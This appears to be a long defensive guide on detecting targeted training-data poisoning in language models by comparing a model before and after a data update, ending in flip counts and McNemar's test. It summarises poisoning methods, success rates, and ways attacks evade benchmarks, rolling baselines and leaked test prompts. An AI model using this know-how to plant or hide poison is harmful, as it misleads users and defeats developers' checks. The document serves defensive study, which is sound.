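# Comparing a model before and after a data update to detect targeted training-data poisoning

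## What targeted poisoning is and why average scores miss it

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what the trained model does. A language model is a program that predicts the next token (roughly a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Its predictions depend on numerical parameters, often billions of them, which training adjusts until the predictions fit the training text, so anyone who can change that text has some influence on the model's answers. Language models are unusually open to poisoning because their developers train them on text that strangers wrote.

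Training usually goes in stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on a very large collection of text, most of it from the web, from which it learns grammar, facts and much else. The resulting model continues a text well but makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses, and often on pairs of responses with the better one marked. Other companies and researchers then fine-tune the model again for their own purposes, often on datasets they download or buy. To keep existing models current, developers also train them on batches of newly collected text, which researchers call continual pretraining. At each of these steps, there is a model from before the new data and one from after it.

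### Kinds of poisoning

Targeted poisoning is meant to change a model's behaviour on a chosen subject, task or input and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. An indiscriminate attack is meant to make the model worse at everything, so ordinary quality tests should show it if it works.

An attacker can target the poisoning by planting a trigger, a word, phrase or pattern in the input that switches the behaviour on. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger that made models answer with gibberish. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it.

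Topic-level poisoning needs no trigger. The subject or task of the request brings out the behaviour, so every user who asks about the subject may get the altered answer. (Papers that define the target as a kind of request, such as writing a poem, call this task-level poisoning.) Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, give an example with real text. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over fires allegedly lit deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages containing the misleading version, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after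 training on corrected versions of the same posts. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson. The effect varied a good deal between training runs (5, 2 and 8 answers out of 12), but no control run exceeded 1 in 12.

Several groups have a motive to poison training data on purpose. Companies have a financial interest in chatbots that recommend their products, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and propagandists want chatbots to repeat their claims. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to fill the web with misleading text so that future models become less useful, and artists who use a tool called Nightshade to alter their images so that AI systems learn badly from them. The article names no specific campaign and reports no model that one has damaged, so it is evidence of motive more than of success. Most of what it describes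 is also closer to indiscriminate poisoning than to targeted poisoning.

Getting planted text into training data is easier than one might expect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines public comment sections as a route. The researchers scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of one openly documented data pipeline. Together, these figures imply that an attempted comment has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. Even so, 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of the training collection that the researchers examined (0.067%). They posted nothing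 on live websites, and other developers' filters may be stricter.

### Attack success and spillover in PoisonForge

Two rates describe how well a targeted attack works. The attack success rate is the share of answers on the target topic that show the planted behaviour, and spillover is the share of answers outside the target topic that show it. The attacker wants a success rate near 100% and spillover near zero.

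*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each training set held 1,000 benign examples, 50 from each of 20 ordinary tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples from one other task, such as writing a poem from a title. Every poisoned response mentioned an item chosen by the attacker, which could be a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. In fixed mode the item was a single string, such as "1997" or "Guatemala". In category mode it could be any member of a class, such as any country in Central America. Each poisoned response mentioned the item either once or five times. GPT-4o wrote the responses, with up to three attempts for each, and a second model graded how naturally the item fitted in, since a clumsy insertion would be easy to notice. The researchers then fine-tuned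 each model for six epochs (passes over the training data). They tested it on 500 fresh prompts for the target task and 500 prompts from 50 other tasks, and counted how often the planted item appeared.

Four kinds of item, two modes and two mention counts make 16 configurations per model. On the poem task, with responses of about 500 words, the attack success rate averaged 38.8% over all models and configurations, but it varied widely. Eleven of the 12 models exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable configuration, and the other, Mistral-7B, reached 57.1%. The highest rate was 91.5%, for Qwen-3-8B with category-mode years and five mentions. Spillover averaged 0.47% overall and somewhat above 1% for two models. It did not exceed 6.6% for any model in any configuration. Model size made no consistent difference.

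What the attacker put into the ten examples mattered much more. Five mentions instead of one roughly doubled the success rate, from 26.0% to 57.7% in fixed mode and from 21.1% to 50.4% in category mode. For years in category mode, the ten poisoned examples contained only 7 different years, but the trained models produced 39 on average, most of which had not appeared in the poison. The models had learned something like a rule to mention a year, so a tester who searched their poems only for the original seven would have missed a large part of the effect. For person names, however, the category-mode success rate was only 12.7%, and the models mostly reused the two or three names they had seen.

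An attack success rate does not separate planted mentions from those the model would have produced anyway. For example, "birds" is one of the planted words in PoisonForge, but a model can mention birds in a poem without having been poisoned. This is one reason to compare two models instead of looking at the rate in one.

The researchers also ran the poisoned models on three standard benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers: MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a short text) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Scores moved up or down by an average of 1.0 percentage point, and the largest change was a 3.4-point improvement. Nearly half of the 36 pairs of model and benchmark improved. Sun and colleagues conclude that standard evaluation does not detect the attack, which seems right for these benchmarks. But the 1.0-point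 average is a less reliable measure of the poison's own effect, because the researchers tested only one configuration, fixed-mode years with five mentions, though it was one of the strongest. They also compared the poisoned models with the originals from before any fine-tuning, so the average includes any effect of the 1,000 benign examples.

The success rates depend heavily on the training set-up, as the following averages from PoisonForge show.

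| What varied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Target task (12 models) | Poem from a title 38.8%; story from a short summary 22.0%; story from given facts 12.3% |
| Length of response (12 models, fixed mode, one mention) | 100 words 33.7%; 500 words 26.0%; 1,000 words 11.4% |
| Parameters updated (3 models) | Small added set (LoRA) 43.1%; all parameters 4.7% |
| Text the model learns to predict (3 models) | Responses only 38.6%; instructions and responses 17.7% |

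The third row is the most important. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. Most of PoisonForge's results come from LoRA. When the researchers updated all parameters, the attack nearly disappeared, although they also used a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments per step), which may account for part of the gap. The setup favored the attack in other ways too. The training set had only 1,010 examples, and the model saw each poisoned one six times. The target tasks are all English creative writing, where an extra year or place name does little harm to the answer and is easy to train in. Sun and colleagues found lower success on tasks whose prompts leave less freedom. However, an attacker could use more than ten poisoned examples. In a small trial with 20 examples on the hardest of the three tasks, success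 rose in 7 of 8 configurations, in one of them from 4.8% to 28.6%. PoisonForge is good evidence that a small LoRA run on unvetted data can go wrong on one task without any sign elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about large training runs.

### Poison in the pretraining data

The study by Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) is more informative for large training runs. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, compared with about 1.8% in PoisonForge. All of their four attacks used triggers except the one they call belief manipulation.

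For this attack, they drew up 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons. They picked the favoured side at random in the product comparisons (HP printers over Epson printers, for example) and always favoured the false answer in the factual ones, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. Each comparison had 50 differently worded questions. They put 40 of these into the training data as short dialogues with the desired answer and held out the other ten for testing. They counted the attack as successful on a test question if the model gave the favoured answer a higher probability than the opposite one.

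The researchers then put the models through alignment training, which is meant to make a model helpful and harmless. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The bias towards the favoured answers survived for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues report its size only in charts, whose scale ends at 25 percentage points above the unpoisoned models, so the surviving effect was moderate. Two of the three attacks with triggers also survived, but the one meant to unlock harmful answers did not. The researchers found no significant differences between poisoned and unpoisoned models on eight standard benchmarks.

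Graf and colleagues later repeated the trigger-free attack on smaller models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using three of the same product comparisons. They counted how often each model preferred the favoured company on held-out questions. Before instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on clean examples), the largest model with 0.1% poison preferred that company 19.0 points more often than a clean model of the same size. After tuning, the difference was 2.6 points. In the smallest model, the difference fell less, from 18.6 to 7.4 points. With only 0.001% poison, the largest model still showed a difference of 11.2 points before instruction tuning.

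These results are less favorable to an attacker than the title of the ICLR paper suggests. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect in Graf and colleagues' larger models, and a remainder of two or three points is hard to tell from chance with 20 held-out questions per comparison. Zhang and colleagues found a consistent remainder in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but they used different fine-tuning data and many more comparisons. It is uncertain whether pretraining poison at these doses outlasts the much longer post-training of a commercial model. The figures suggest that a test run before fine-tuning would have a considerably larger effect to detect than the same test on the finished assistant.

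### Medical misinformation and the benchmarks that missed it

A narrow error could probably do the most harm in medicine. Alber, Yang and colleagues published a study of medical data poisoning in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre whose neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the team, the researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, and found a significantly greater risk of medical harm after corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data. According to Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, which quotes the study, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 generated articles that cost US$5 to produce, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 percent.

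NYU Langone reports that the most popular open-source medical benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models, and *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), a survey of attacks on AI agents, states that these models performed about as well as clean ones. This result is stronger than the one from PoisonForge in one respect, because a medical benchmark at least tests the right field, while a science quiz would not be expected to detect odd poems. But a medical benchmark covers a limited number of conditions and treatments, and it mostly cannot detect what a model says about the others. The 4.8 percent increase is also small, so even a test focused on vaccines would need many questions to establish it.

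Targeted poisoning typically leaves standard benchmark scores stable, but not always. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, simulated a bad data update by continuing the pretraining of existing models on text about a few dozen facts, some of it false. The models gave the false answer to 27–33% of questions about those facts when half of the text was false, and to over 55% when 90% or more was false. Scores for truthfulness and alignment changed little in most conditions, but HellaSwag scores fell severely, far more than after an equally long update without false text. The update contained only statements about these few facts, which would be unusual for a real update, so the drop may reflect this extreme setup more than poisoning in general.

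### The arithmetic of averages

An average score can miss a targeted attack because the benchmark has no questions on the target. MMLU, for example, doesn't test poem-writing. But the average will usually miss the attack even when the benchmark covers the target. If a benchmark gives equal weight to N topics and an attack moves the score on one of them by d points, the average moves by d/N. With 500 topics, a 50-point change on one topic moves the average by 0.1 point, while comparing that topic's scores before and after the update still shows the 50-point change.

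In a differential test, the tester puts the same fixed questions to the updated model and to a reference model, which either predates the data change or was trained without it. The tester then compares the two models' answers topic by topic. The change on each topic is called its shift. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers to measure it. If the update turned a model from neutral to enthusiastic about one brand of printer, the shift would show this, even though neither answer would count as wrong on an exam.

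Results from Tian and Rizoiu, who also taught models false capital cities, show how little a movement of 0.1 point means. With 1,000 false statements per target, the eight models they tested preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct questions. In a separate experiment with one of these models, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, they trained one copy on false capitals and another in the same way on the true ones, then tested both on all 14,042 MMLU questions. The copy trained on false capitals scored 0.31 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 points lower to 0.24 points higher. That interval is 1.1 points wide, so this comparison could not reliably detect a difference of 0.1 point.

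Compared with the original model from before the update, though, the score had fallen by 4.39 points. Nearly all of that drop came from the additional training itself, since truthful training caused it too. The drop also varied by subject. Global Facts lost 12.0 points after the training on false capitals but only 2.0 after a separate training on a false statement about the spleen, a difference that a topic-by-topic comparison should reveal. But Abstract Algebra, which has nothing to do with capitals or the spleen, lost at least 10 points after both, so a large shift on one topic is not by itself evidence of an attack.

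## Choosing the reference model and building the test set

Testers first choose a reference model for the differential test. The four realistic options differ in what they isolate and in the resources they require.

### Four kinds of reference model

The last release is the easiest choice because the developer already has it, and any difference between it and the updated model comes from the latest update. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) uses this comparison to detect Trojans, another name for planted behaviours. It treats each fine-tuned model as a new software version to be checked against its predecessor before release, though it compares the models' internals rather than their answers. The method assumes that the defender still has the original clean training set, a clean test set and a small trusted sample of the new data. A developer could meet these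 conditions, but an outside tester usually could not.

Comparing the current model with an older release, kept fixed while the updates continue, shows everything that has changed since that release. This includes a lot of general drift, which is change across many topics caused by ordinary retraining. After a year of updates, a model may answer differently about a company because the company has changed. Someone also has to keep the old model running, which customers of a commercial service cannot do. In 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complained in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that OpenAI kept dated versions of its models for only a few months. Stored answers can partly replace an old model, but only for questions the tester asked at the time.

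People who download a fine-tuned model can often download the untuned base model too, and may have no other reference. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes an audit built on this comparison. One part of the audit looks for words and phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers to a task, and discards those that the base model also produces. In 430 checks on clean models, this part raised 96 false alarms without the base model's answers and none with them. Using the base model's answers also reduced the number of poisoned models flagged, from 107 to 64 of 108. That loss is smaller than it looks, because 55 of the 108 attacks had put the planted content into fewer than 60% of the answers, and many of the extra flags may have come from phrases unrelated to the poison.

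The "base" model in the main experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. A model that had only been pretrained would be a worse reference for a question-and-answer test because it often continues a question instead of answering it. Much of the difference between the models before and after the update would then reflect the general effect of learning to be an assistant.

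To isolate the effect of the new data, a developer can train a second model in the same way but without the new batch. If the update consists only of further training on that batch, leaving it out reproduces the last release, so the developer must substitute an equally large batch of trusted text. Tian and Rizoiu did something similar when they trained one copy of a model on false capitals and another on true ones. The two copies' MMLU scores were much closer to each other than to the original model's. In Localize-and-Detect, Sun and colleagues trained "matched clean" models on examples of the target task with their original responses, to check that training on the task alone did not set off the audit.

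A model retrained without particular data is the best reference for attributing a shift to that data, but it requires a second training run. This is trivial for a LoRA run on a thousand examples, but probably too expensive to do at every update for a large model in continual pretraining. Two runs on the same data also differ by chance, as the bushfire experiment showed, so a single retrained model is not a perfect control. Developers have more reason to retrain after an alarm, when they have a particular source to leave out.

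| Reference model | Where a difference can come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last release | The latest update | Misses slow attacks |
| Older fixed release | All updates since that release | Much general drift; the old model must stay available |
| Untuned base model | The whole of fine-tuning | Shares any poison from pretraining; much else changes too |
| Model retrained without the new batch | The new batch, and chance differences between runs | Needs a second training run |

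### Poison spread over many updates

If a tester always compares the new model with the last release, the reference is a rolling one that moves forward with every update. An attacker can exploit this by adding a little poison to each batch. Suppose each update raises the share of favourable answers about a company by 3 percentage points. On 200 prompts that is six more favourable answers, a difference chance could easily produce. After ten updates the share has risen by 30 points, or 60 answers, but no comparison with the previous release has shown a rise of more than about six. A comparison with the release from before the first poisoned batch shows all 60.

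An attack can move the baseline it is measured against, a problem security researchers met long before chatbots. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector that learned what normal network traffic looks like from one week of data, then flagged unusual traffic the next week. The attacker added extra traffic beforehand so that a later denial-of-service attack (flooding a network until it fails) would seem normal. The detector missed 4% of such attacks when trained on clean data, but 24% when the attacker had raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% in a single week. In a slower "Boiling Frog" strategy, the attacker raised traffic by only 5% a week over three weeks and had a 50% chance of evading detection. The parallel with language models is imperfect, since this detector itself learned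 from the poisoned data and a differential test does not.

Attackers might be able to poison a chatbot slowly without planting documents. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, points out that some developers train their models on user feedback. Attackers with no access to the developer's systems could repeatedly coax biased answers out of a model and reward them with a "thumbs up", which could gradually shift its behaviour. The report describes this as a possibility, so it isn't evidence that the attack would work at a realistic scale.

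It makes sense to use both the last release and a fixed release as references. Comparison with the last release shows roughly when a sudden change happened, and comparison with the fixed release shows slow accumulation. Using both requires one more set of answers per test. The fixed reference eventually becomes too old to be useful, but replacing it means accepting everything that has accumulated up to that point. A tester should therefore replace it rarely, and only after carefully comparing it with its successor.

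### When the reference is already poisoned

Suppose an attack adds *a* points to the favourable rate in the updated model and *b* points in the reference model. The shift is then *a* − *b*, apart from ordinary changes. If the same poison works equally well in both models, this difference is zero, however biased the models are.

The base model is a particularly risky reference because fine-tuned models inherit what their base learned in pretraining, so both models may carry the same poison. The comparison can even suggest a bias opposite to the one the attacker planted. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, for example, clean instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference. Other things being equal, a tester who compared the poisoned base with its tuned version would see answers shift against the company that the attacker had promoted.

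No choice of test questions can make up for a reference model that was trained on the poison. The reference has to predate the poison or be trained on data without it. Where neither is possible, the tester can examine the updated model's preferences directly, for example by checking whether it favours one printer company much more than comparable ones. The tester can also compare it with a model from another developer. Both checks give weak evidence, because models can favour some companies for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and two developers who use the same web archive may have trained on the same poison.

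### Conditions to hold equal

A shift is evidence about training data only if nothing else that affects the answers changed between the two runs. The most obvious other thing that could change is the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every conversation. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, spent a few hours bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI explained that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the change had circumvented its review process. Although the training data had not been altered, by xAI's account, a before-and-after test run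 through the public chatbot would have shown a large shift on one political subject, much as topic-level poisoning would.

Less dramatic changes can also matter. In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the models:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering.
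- From 26 March, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.
- On 16 April, a new line in the system prompt limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more.

Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. When the company tested the prompt line by line on a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The new line was released the same day as Opus 4.7, so comparing the product before and after that day would measure both changes at once. To isolate the effect of training, the tester should give both models the same system prompt, even if the developer ships each with its own.

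A limit on answer length can alone change what a test finds. Localize-and-Detect's check for recurring phrases caught 7 of 18 poisoned models when answers were limited to 128 tokens and 15 when the limit was 1,024, because longer answers more often contained the planted content. Access to tools can also change the results. A model that can search the web may pick up a company's latest bad press during the test, and the tester could mistake this for an effect of training. The safest options are to turn search off or give both models the same saved pages.

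Numerical precision is easier to overlook. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of its terms. On graphics processors, the order depends partly on how many requests are handled together. In one example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in another. The runs differed only in such technical details, but the second continued with "have" instead of "know", and everything after that word could differ.

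A model can give different answers on different hardware or at different batch sizes (how many requests the system handles at once), even under greedy decoding, where it always takes the most probable token. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 configurations that varied the batch size and the type and number of processors. With the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. Ordinary chat models varied less, by under 2 points on every test in the paper's main results. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, also found that two 16-bit formats gave different greedy outputs on identical hardware. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that regression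 suites, which check that a new version has not broken anything, often depend on outputs being deterministic when they are not.

In a test of favourable and unfavourable answers, rounding is probably a smaller problem than the system prompt, because rounding mostly adds scatter on all topics and there is no obvious reason why it should favour one company. But faults in the serving software can affect answers more. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit calculations sometimes excluded the most probable token. Another fault sent 16% of requests for one model to the wrong kind of server in the worst hour. The company admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, which did not show the problems users were reporting.

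The last condition to hold constant is the scoring model. A test can produce 10,000 answers, too many to read by hand, so testers often have a second language model judge each one. If the supplier updates this judge between the two runs, the scores can change even when the answers don't. Testers can prevent this by saving all the answers and having one version of the judge score both sets together, without telling it which model wrote which answer. Running the two models in the same session, with their requests mixed together, also holds most of the other conditions constant.

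### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is a well-known example of how questions and scoring can distort a comparison between model versions. It compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. In the paper's first version, one test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

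Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. They concluded that the March version of GPT-4 had almost always guessed that a number was prime, while the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In their view, all four versions were equally bad at the task, and the study had measured a change in the models' default guess.

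In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 questions, half about primes and half about composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 scored about what a model would get by always giving the same answer (50%), but the March version did much better, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that all four model versions were equally bad seems too strong for these questions. They had excluded composites that are easy to recognise, which may explain part of the disagreement. Their main point still holds, because balancing the questions cut GPT-4's fall from 95 points to 33.

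If every prompt about a company in a poisoning test has the form "Is this company reliable?", a model that has become more likely to say yes to any question will seem to have become more favorable to the company. Some prompts should therefore ask whether the company is unreliable, and others should not be yes-or-no questions.

The result of the paper's programming test depended on how the answers were scored. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks although the prompt had asked for code only. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct. In the revision, the researchers removed the extra text and ran the programs again, and the June version scored 70%, up from 52%. The original scoring had still detected a real change, since a program that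 expects bare code would have broken in June, so a tester has to decide beforehand which kind of change matters.

Another part of the revised study is a better example for a differential test. Chen and colleagues asked each version 1,506 opinion-poll questions, and 27% of GPT-3.5's opinions changed between March and June. To find out how much of this was chance, they also ran each version twice. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions and the June version's on 7.0%, so most of the change was real. Running each version twice takes little extra work, and any poisoning test should include it.

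GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the poll questions in March but only 22.1% in June, and it refused at least some of them because they were subjective. A tester who counted refusals as unfavourable answers would wrongly conclude that an update like this had made the model less favourable towards nearly everyone. Counting refusals separately avoids this mistake.

### Choosing topics and writing prompts

Many of the techniques for building such a test come from software engineering. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software one behaviour at a time instead of by its average accuracy. The tester fills in a table with a row for each capability and a column for each type of test. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains the three types. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples to check one behaviour. An invariance test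 changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, while a directional expectation test changes it in a way that should alter the answer as predicted. In one of the CheckList user studies, people who used the method wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

CheckList tests whether a single model behaves as it should, but its types of test are also useful for writing prompts for a differential test, which checks whether two models behave alike. For example, replacing a company's name with a competitor's in an otherwise identical prompt can show whether the updated model has become more positive about one company or about the whole industry.

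Researchers began testing ChatGPT repeatedly on a fixed set of questions soon after its release. *ChatLog* (2023) asked it questions from 21 benchmarks every month and every day to track changes that a comparison of two fixed versions could miss. Companies have since moved towards testing every change this way. After the problems of spring 2026, Anthropic committed to running a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

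For poisoning, the choice of topics matters most because it determines the test's coverage, which is the part of the model's possible inputs that the test set represents. One way to choose topics is by what is at stake. A hospital would want to include vaccines and common drugs, and a bank would want to include the products it sells. Another way is to look at the new data. If a batch contains far more text about a small printer company than earlier batches did, that company belongs in the test, although a news event may well explain the increase. It helps to use both methods, because poison can be too sparse to stand out in a count of names, and a list based on stakes will leave out things nobody thought important. Topics can also be kinds of request. The attacks in PoisonForge worked on poems and stories, which a list of companies and politicians would miss.

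The test also needs control topics, which the attack should not affect, to estimate general drift. Good controls resemble the topics under suspicion but are not so close that the attack affects them too. For a printer company, other manufacturers of office equipment are more informative than a remote subject such as abstract algebra. But Epson is a poor control for HP, because an attack that favours HP over Epson will probably make the answers about Epson less favourable.

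Prompts should differ in more than a word or two. People ask for recommendations, summaries, comparisons and letters of complaint, and an attack may show in only some of these, so merely rewording the prompts can weaken detection. Prompts also should not reveal what the tester suspects. Most of Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire prompts, for example, did not mention arson. The choice of prompts limits any later description of how the models differ, because testers can't describe a change that no prompt has brought out.

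One answer per prompt is a poor guide to how the model usually responds. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers and reporting the average with error bars. In Localize-and-Detect, Sun and colleagues drew 90 answers per task from at most 30 prompts. A tester learns less from more answers to the same prompt than from answers to new prompts, because the quirks of a prompt's wording affect every answer to it. With a limited budget, it is usually better to add prompts before drawing more answers per prompt.

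The prompts have to stay private. An attacker who knows them can add training examples that give normal answers to these questions, and the model will then pass the test while other users get the altered answers. A published test set can also end up in the next collection of web text by accident. Accidental overlap may do little harm. Some test prompts in Localize-and-Detect had also served as inputs in the poisoned training examples, but removing them changed the detection result for only one of the 108 models. This result doesn't show what happens when an attacker has seen the test, though. The prompts are hard to keep private when the tester has to send them to another company's service, which may store them.

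For this reason, and because questions go out of date, the tester should freeze only part of the set as a core for comparing many updates, and replace the rest at each test. If the model's answers on a topic shift on the new prompts but not on the core, the core may have leaked. The new prompts have no stored answers, so the tester must also run them on the reference model, which is another reason to keep that model running.

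### The running example

The calculations in later sections use the following invented case. A developer regularly updates a chatbot with newly collected text. The test set covers 50 topics, each a named company, person, product or policy, with 200 prompts per topic. At each update, the tester gives all 10,000 prompts to both the last release and the updated model, using the same system prompt, settings and software, with web search off. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model answers each prompt once.

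The same version of a scoring model then marks every answer as favourable or not favourable. Neutral answers and refusals count as not favourable, and the tester also records refusals separately. If the updated model gives 116 favourable answers out of 200 about a company and the last release gave 100 out of 200, the rates are 58% and 50%, a shift of 8 percentage points.

The developer also has records of ten earlier clean updates, meaning updates known or believed to contain no poison. In this example they contain none, though a real developer could seldom be sure of that. Each update has 50 topics, so together they provide 500 examples of how much the answers on a topic change without an attack.

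## Measuring how far the answers on one topic have moved

After both models have answered the test prompts, the tester needs to measure how far the answers on each topic have moved. The tester can count or score something specific, such as how often each model recommends a company, which shows both the size and the direction of the shift. The tester can also compare the answers as a whole, or the probabilities behind them. This picks up changes nobody thought to count, but it shows only that the two models differ.

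### Counting words and recommendations

The simplest measure is the share of answers that contain a given string, such as a brand name. With *n* answers per model:

shift = (updated answers with the string) / *n* − (reference answers with the string) / *n*

One measure is the change in the share of answers that contain a chosen string, such as a brand name. Each answer counts once, however often it repeats the string. If 30 of 200 printer recommendations name HP before an update and 70 of 200 name it afterwards, the shift is 20 percentage points. The tester needs only the text of the answers, so the measure works on any commercial chatbot, and the counting requires no judgement, so a computer can do it. PoisonForge's attack success rates are shares of this kind.

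Counting how often a company's name appears can't distinguish "buy an HP" from "avoid HP". Asking for a single recommendation and counting which company the model picks mostly solves this. Paraphrase is harder to handle. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, points out that name counts miss rewording that a comparison of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) can detect. However, two answers that recommend rival printers in otherwise identical words may have very similar embeddings, so this comparison could miss the change of brand.

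The tester also has to know which string to count, and the planted string is not always the one whose frequency rises most. In one attack in Localize-and-Detect, Sun and colleagues planted the names of Central American countries in poems. The poisoned model named one of these countries in 52% of its poems, but it used the word "shiny", which happened to occur in 3 of the 10 poisoned examples, in 74%.

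### Scoring stance and correctness

A person or a second language model can instead score each answer, for example on whether it is favourable or correct. The shift is the updated model's average score minus the reference model's. The tester again needs only the text of the answers, plus a scorer with clear instructions. This method catches praise in any wording and can catch a false medical claim that shares no phrase with the poisoned documents.

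Scoring misses any change that the instructions don't cover. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, describes this weakness in a statistic that records only the type of outcome, such as whether the model answered or abstained. If the type stays the same, the statistic can't detect a change in the answer's content. In the running example, an answer that goes from favourable to glowing still counts as favourable, and so does a favourable answer that adds an invented safety award. A five-point scale would register the first change, though scorers are probably less consistent on a finer scale. Detecting the second requires a separate question about accuracy.

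### Flips and McNemar's test

On one topic in the running example, a company, favourable answers rise from 80 of 200 to 108 of 200, or from 40% to 54%. Because both models answered the same prompts, the tester can also see which individual answers changed:

| | Updated model favourable | Updated model not favourable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference model favourable** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **Reference model not favourable** | 36 | 84 | 120 |
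| **Total** | 108 | 92 | 200 |

A prompt flips if its answer changes category after the update. Here, 36 of the 200 prompts flipped towards favourable and 8 flipped away, so the shift is (36 − 8) / 200, or 14 percentage points. To count flips, the tester needs each prompt's score from before and after the update, because the difference between the total favourable answers in each run gives only the net change.

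Counting flips can reveal a change that doesn't appear in the totals. If 30 answers had flipped each way, the shift would be zero even though 30% of the answers had changed category. An attack that made the model praise a company to home users and criticise it to business customers could produce this pattern. The tester would find it by splitting the prompts by type of customer. But some flips occur even when the model hasn't changed, and running each model twice shows roughly how many.

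McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses the flips to check whether chance could explain the shift. Its null hypothesis is that a flip is equally likely to go either way. The 156 prompts on which the models agree say nothing about this, so the test ignores them. With *b* flips one way and *c* the other, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (36 − 8)² / (36 + 8) = 784 / 44 ≈ 17.8

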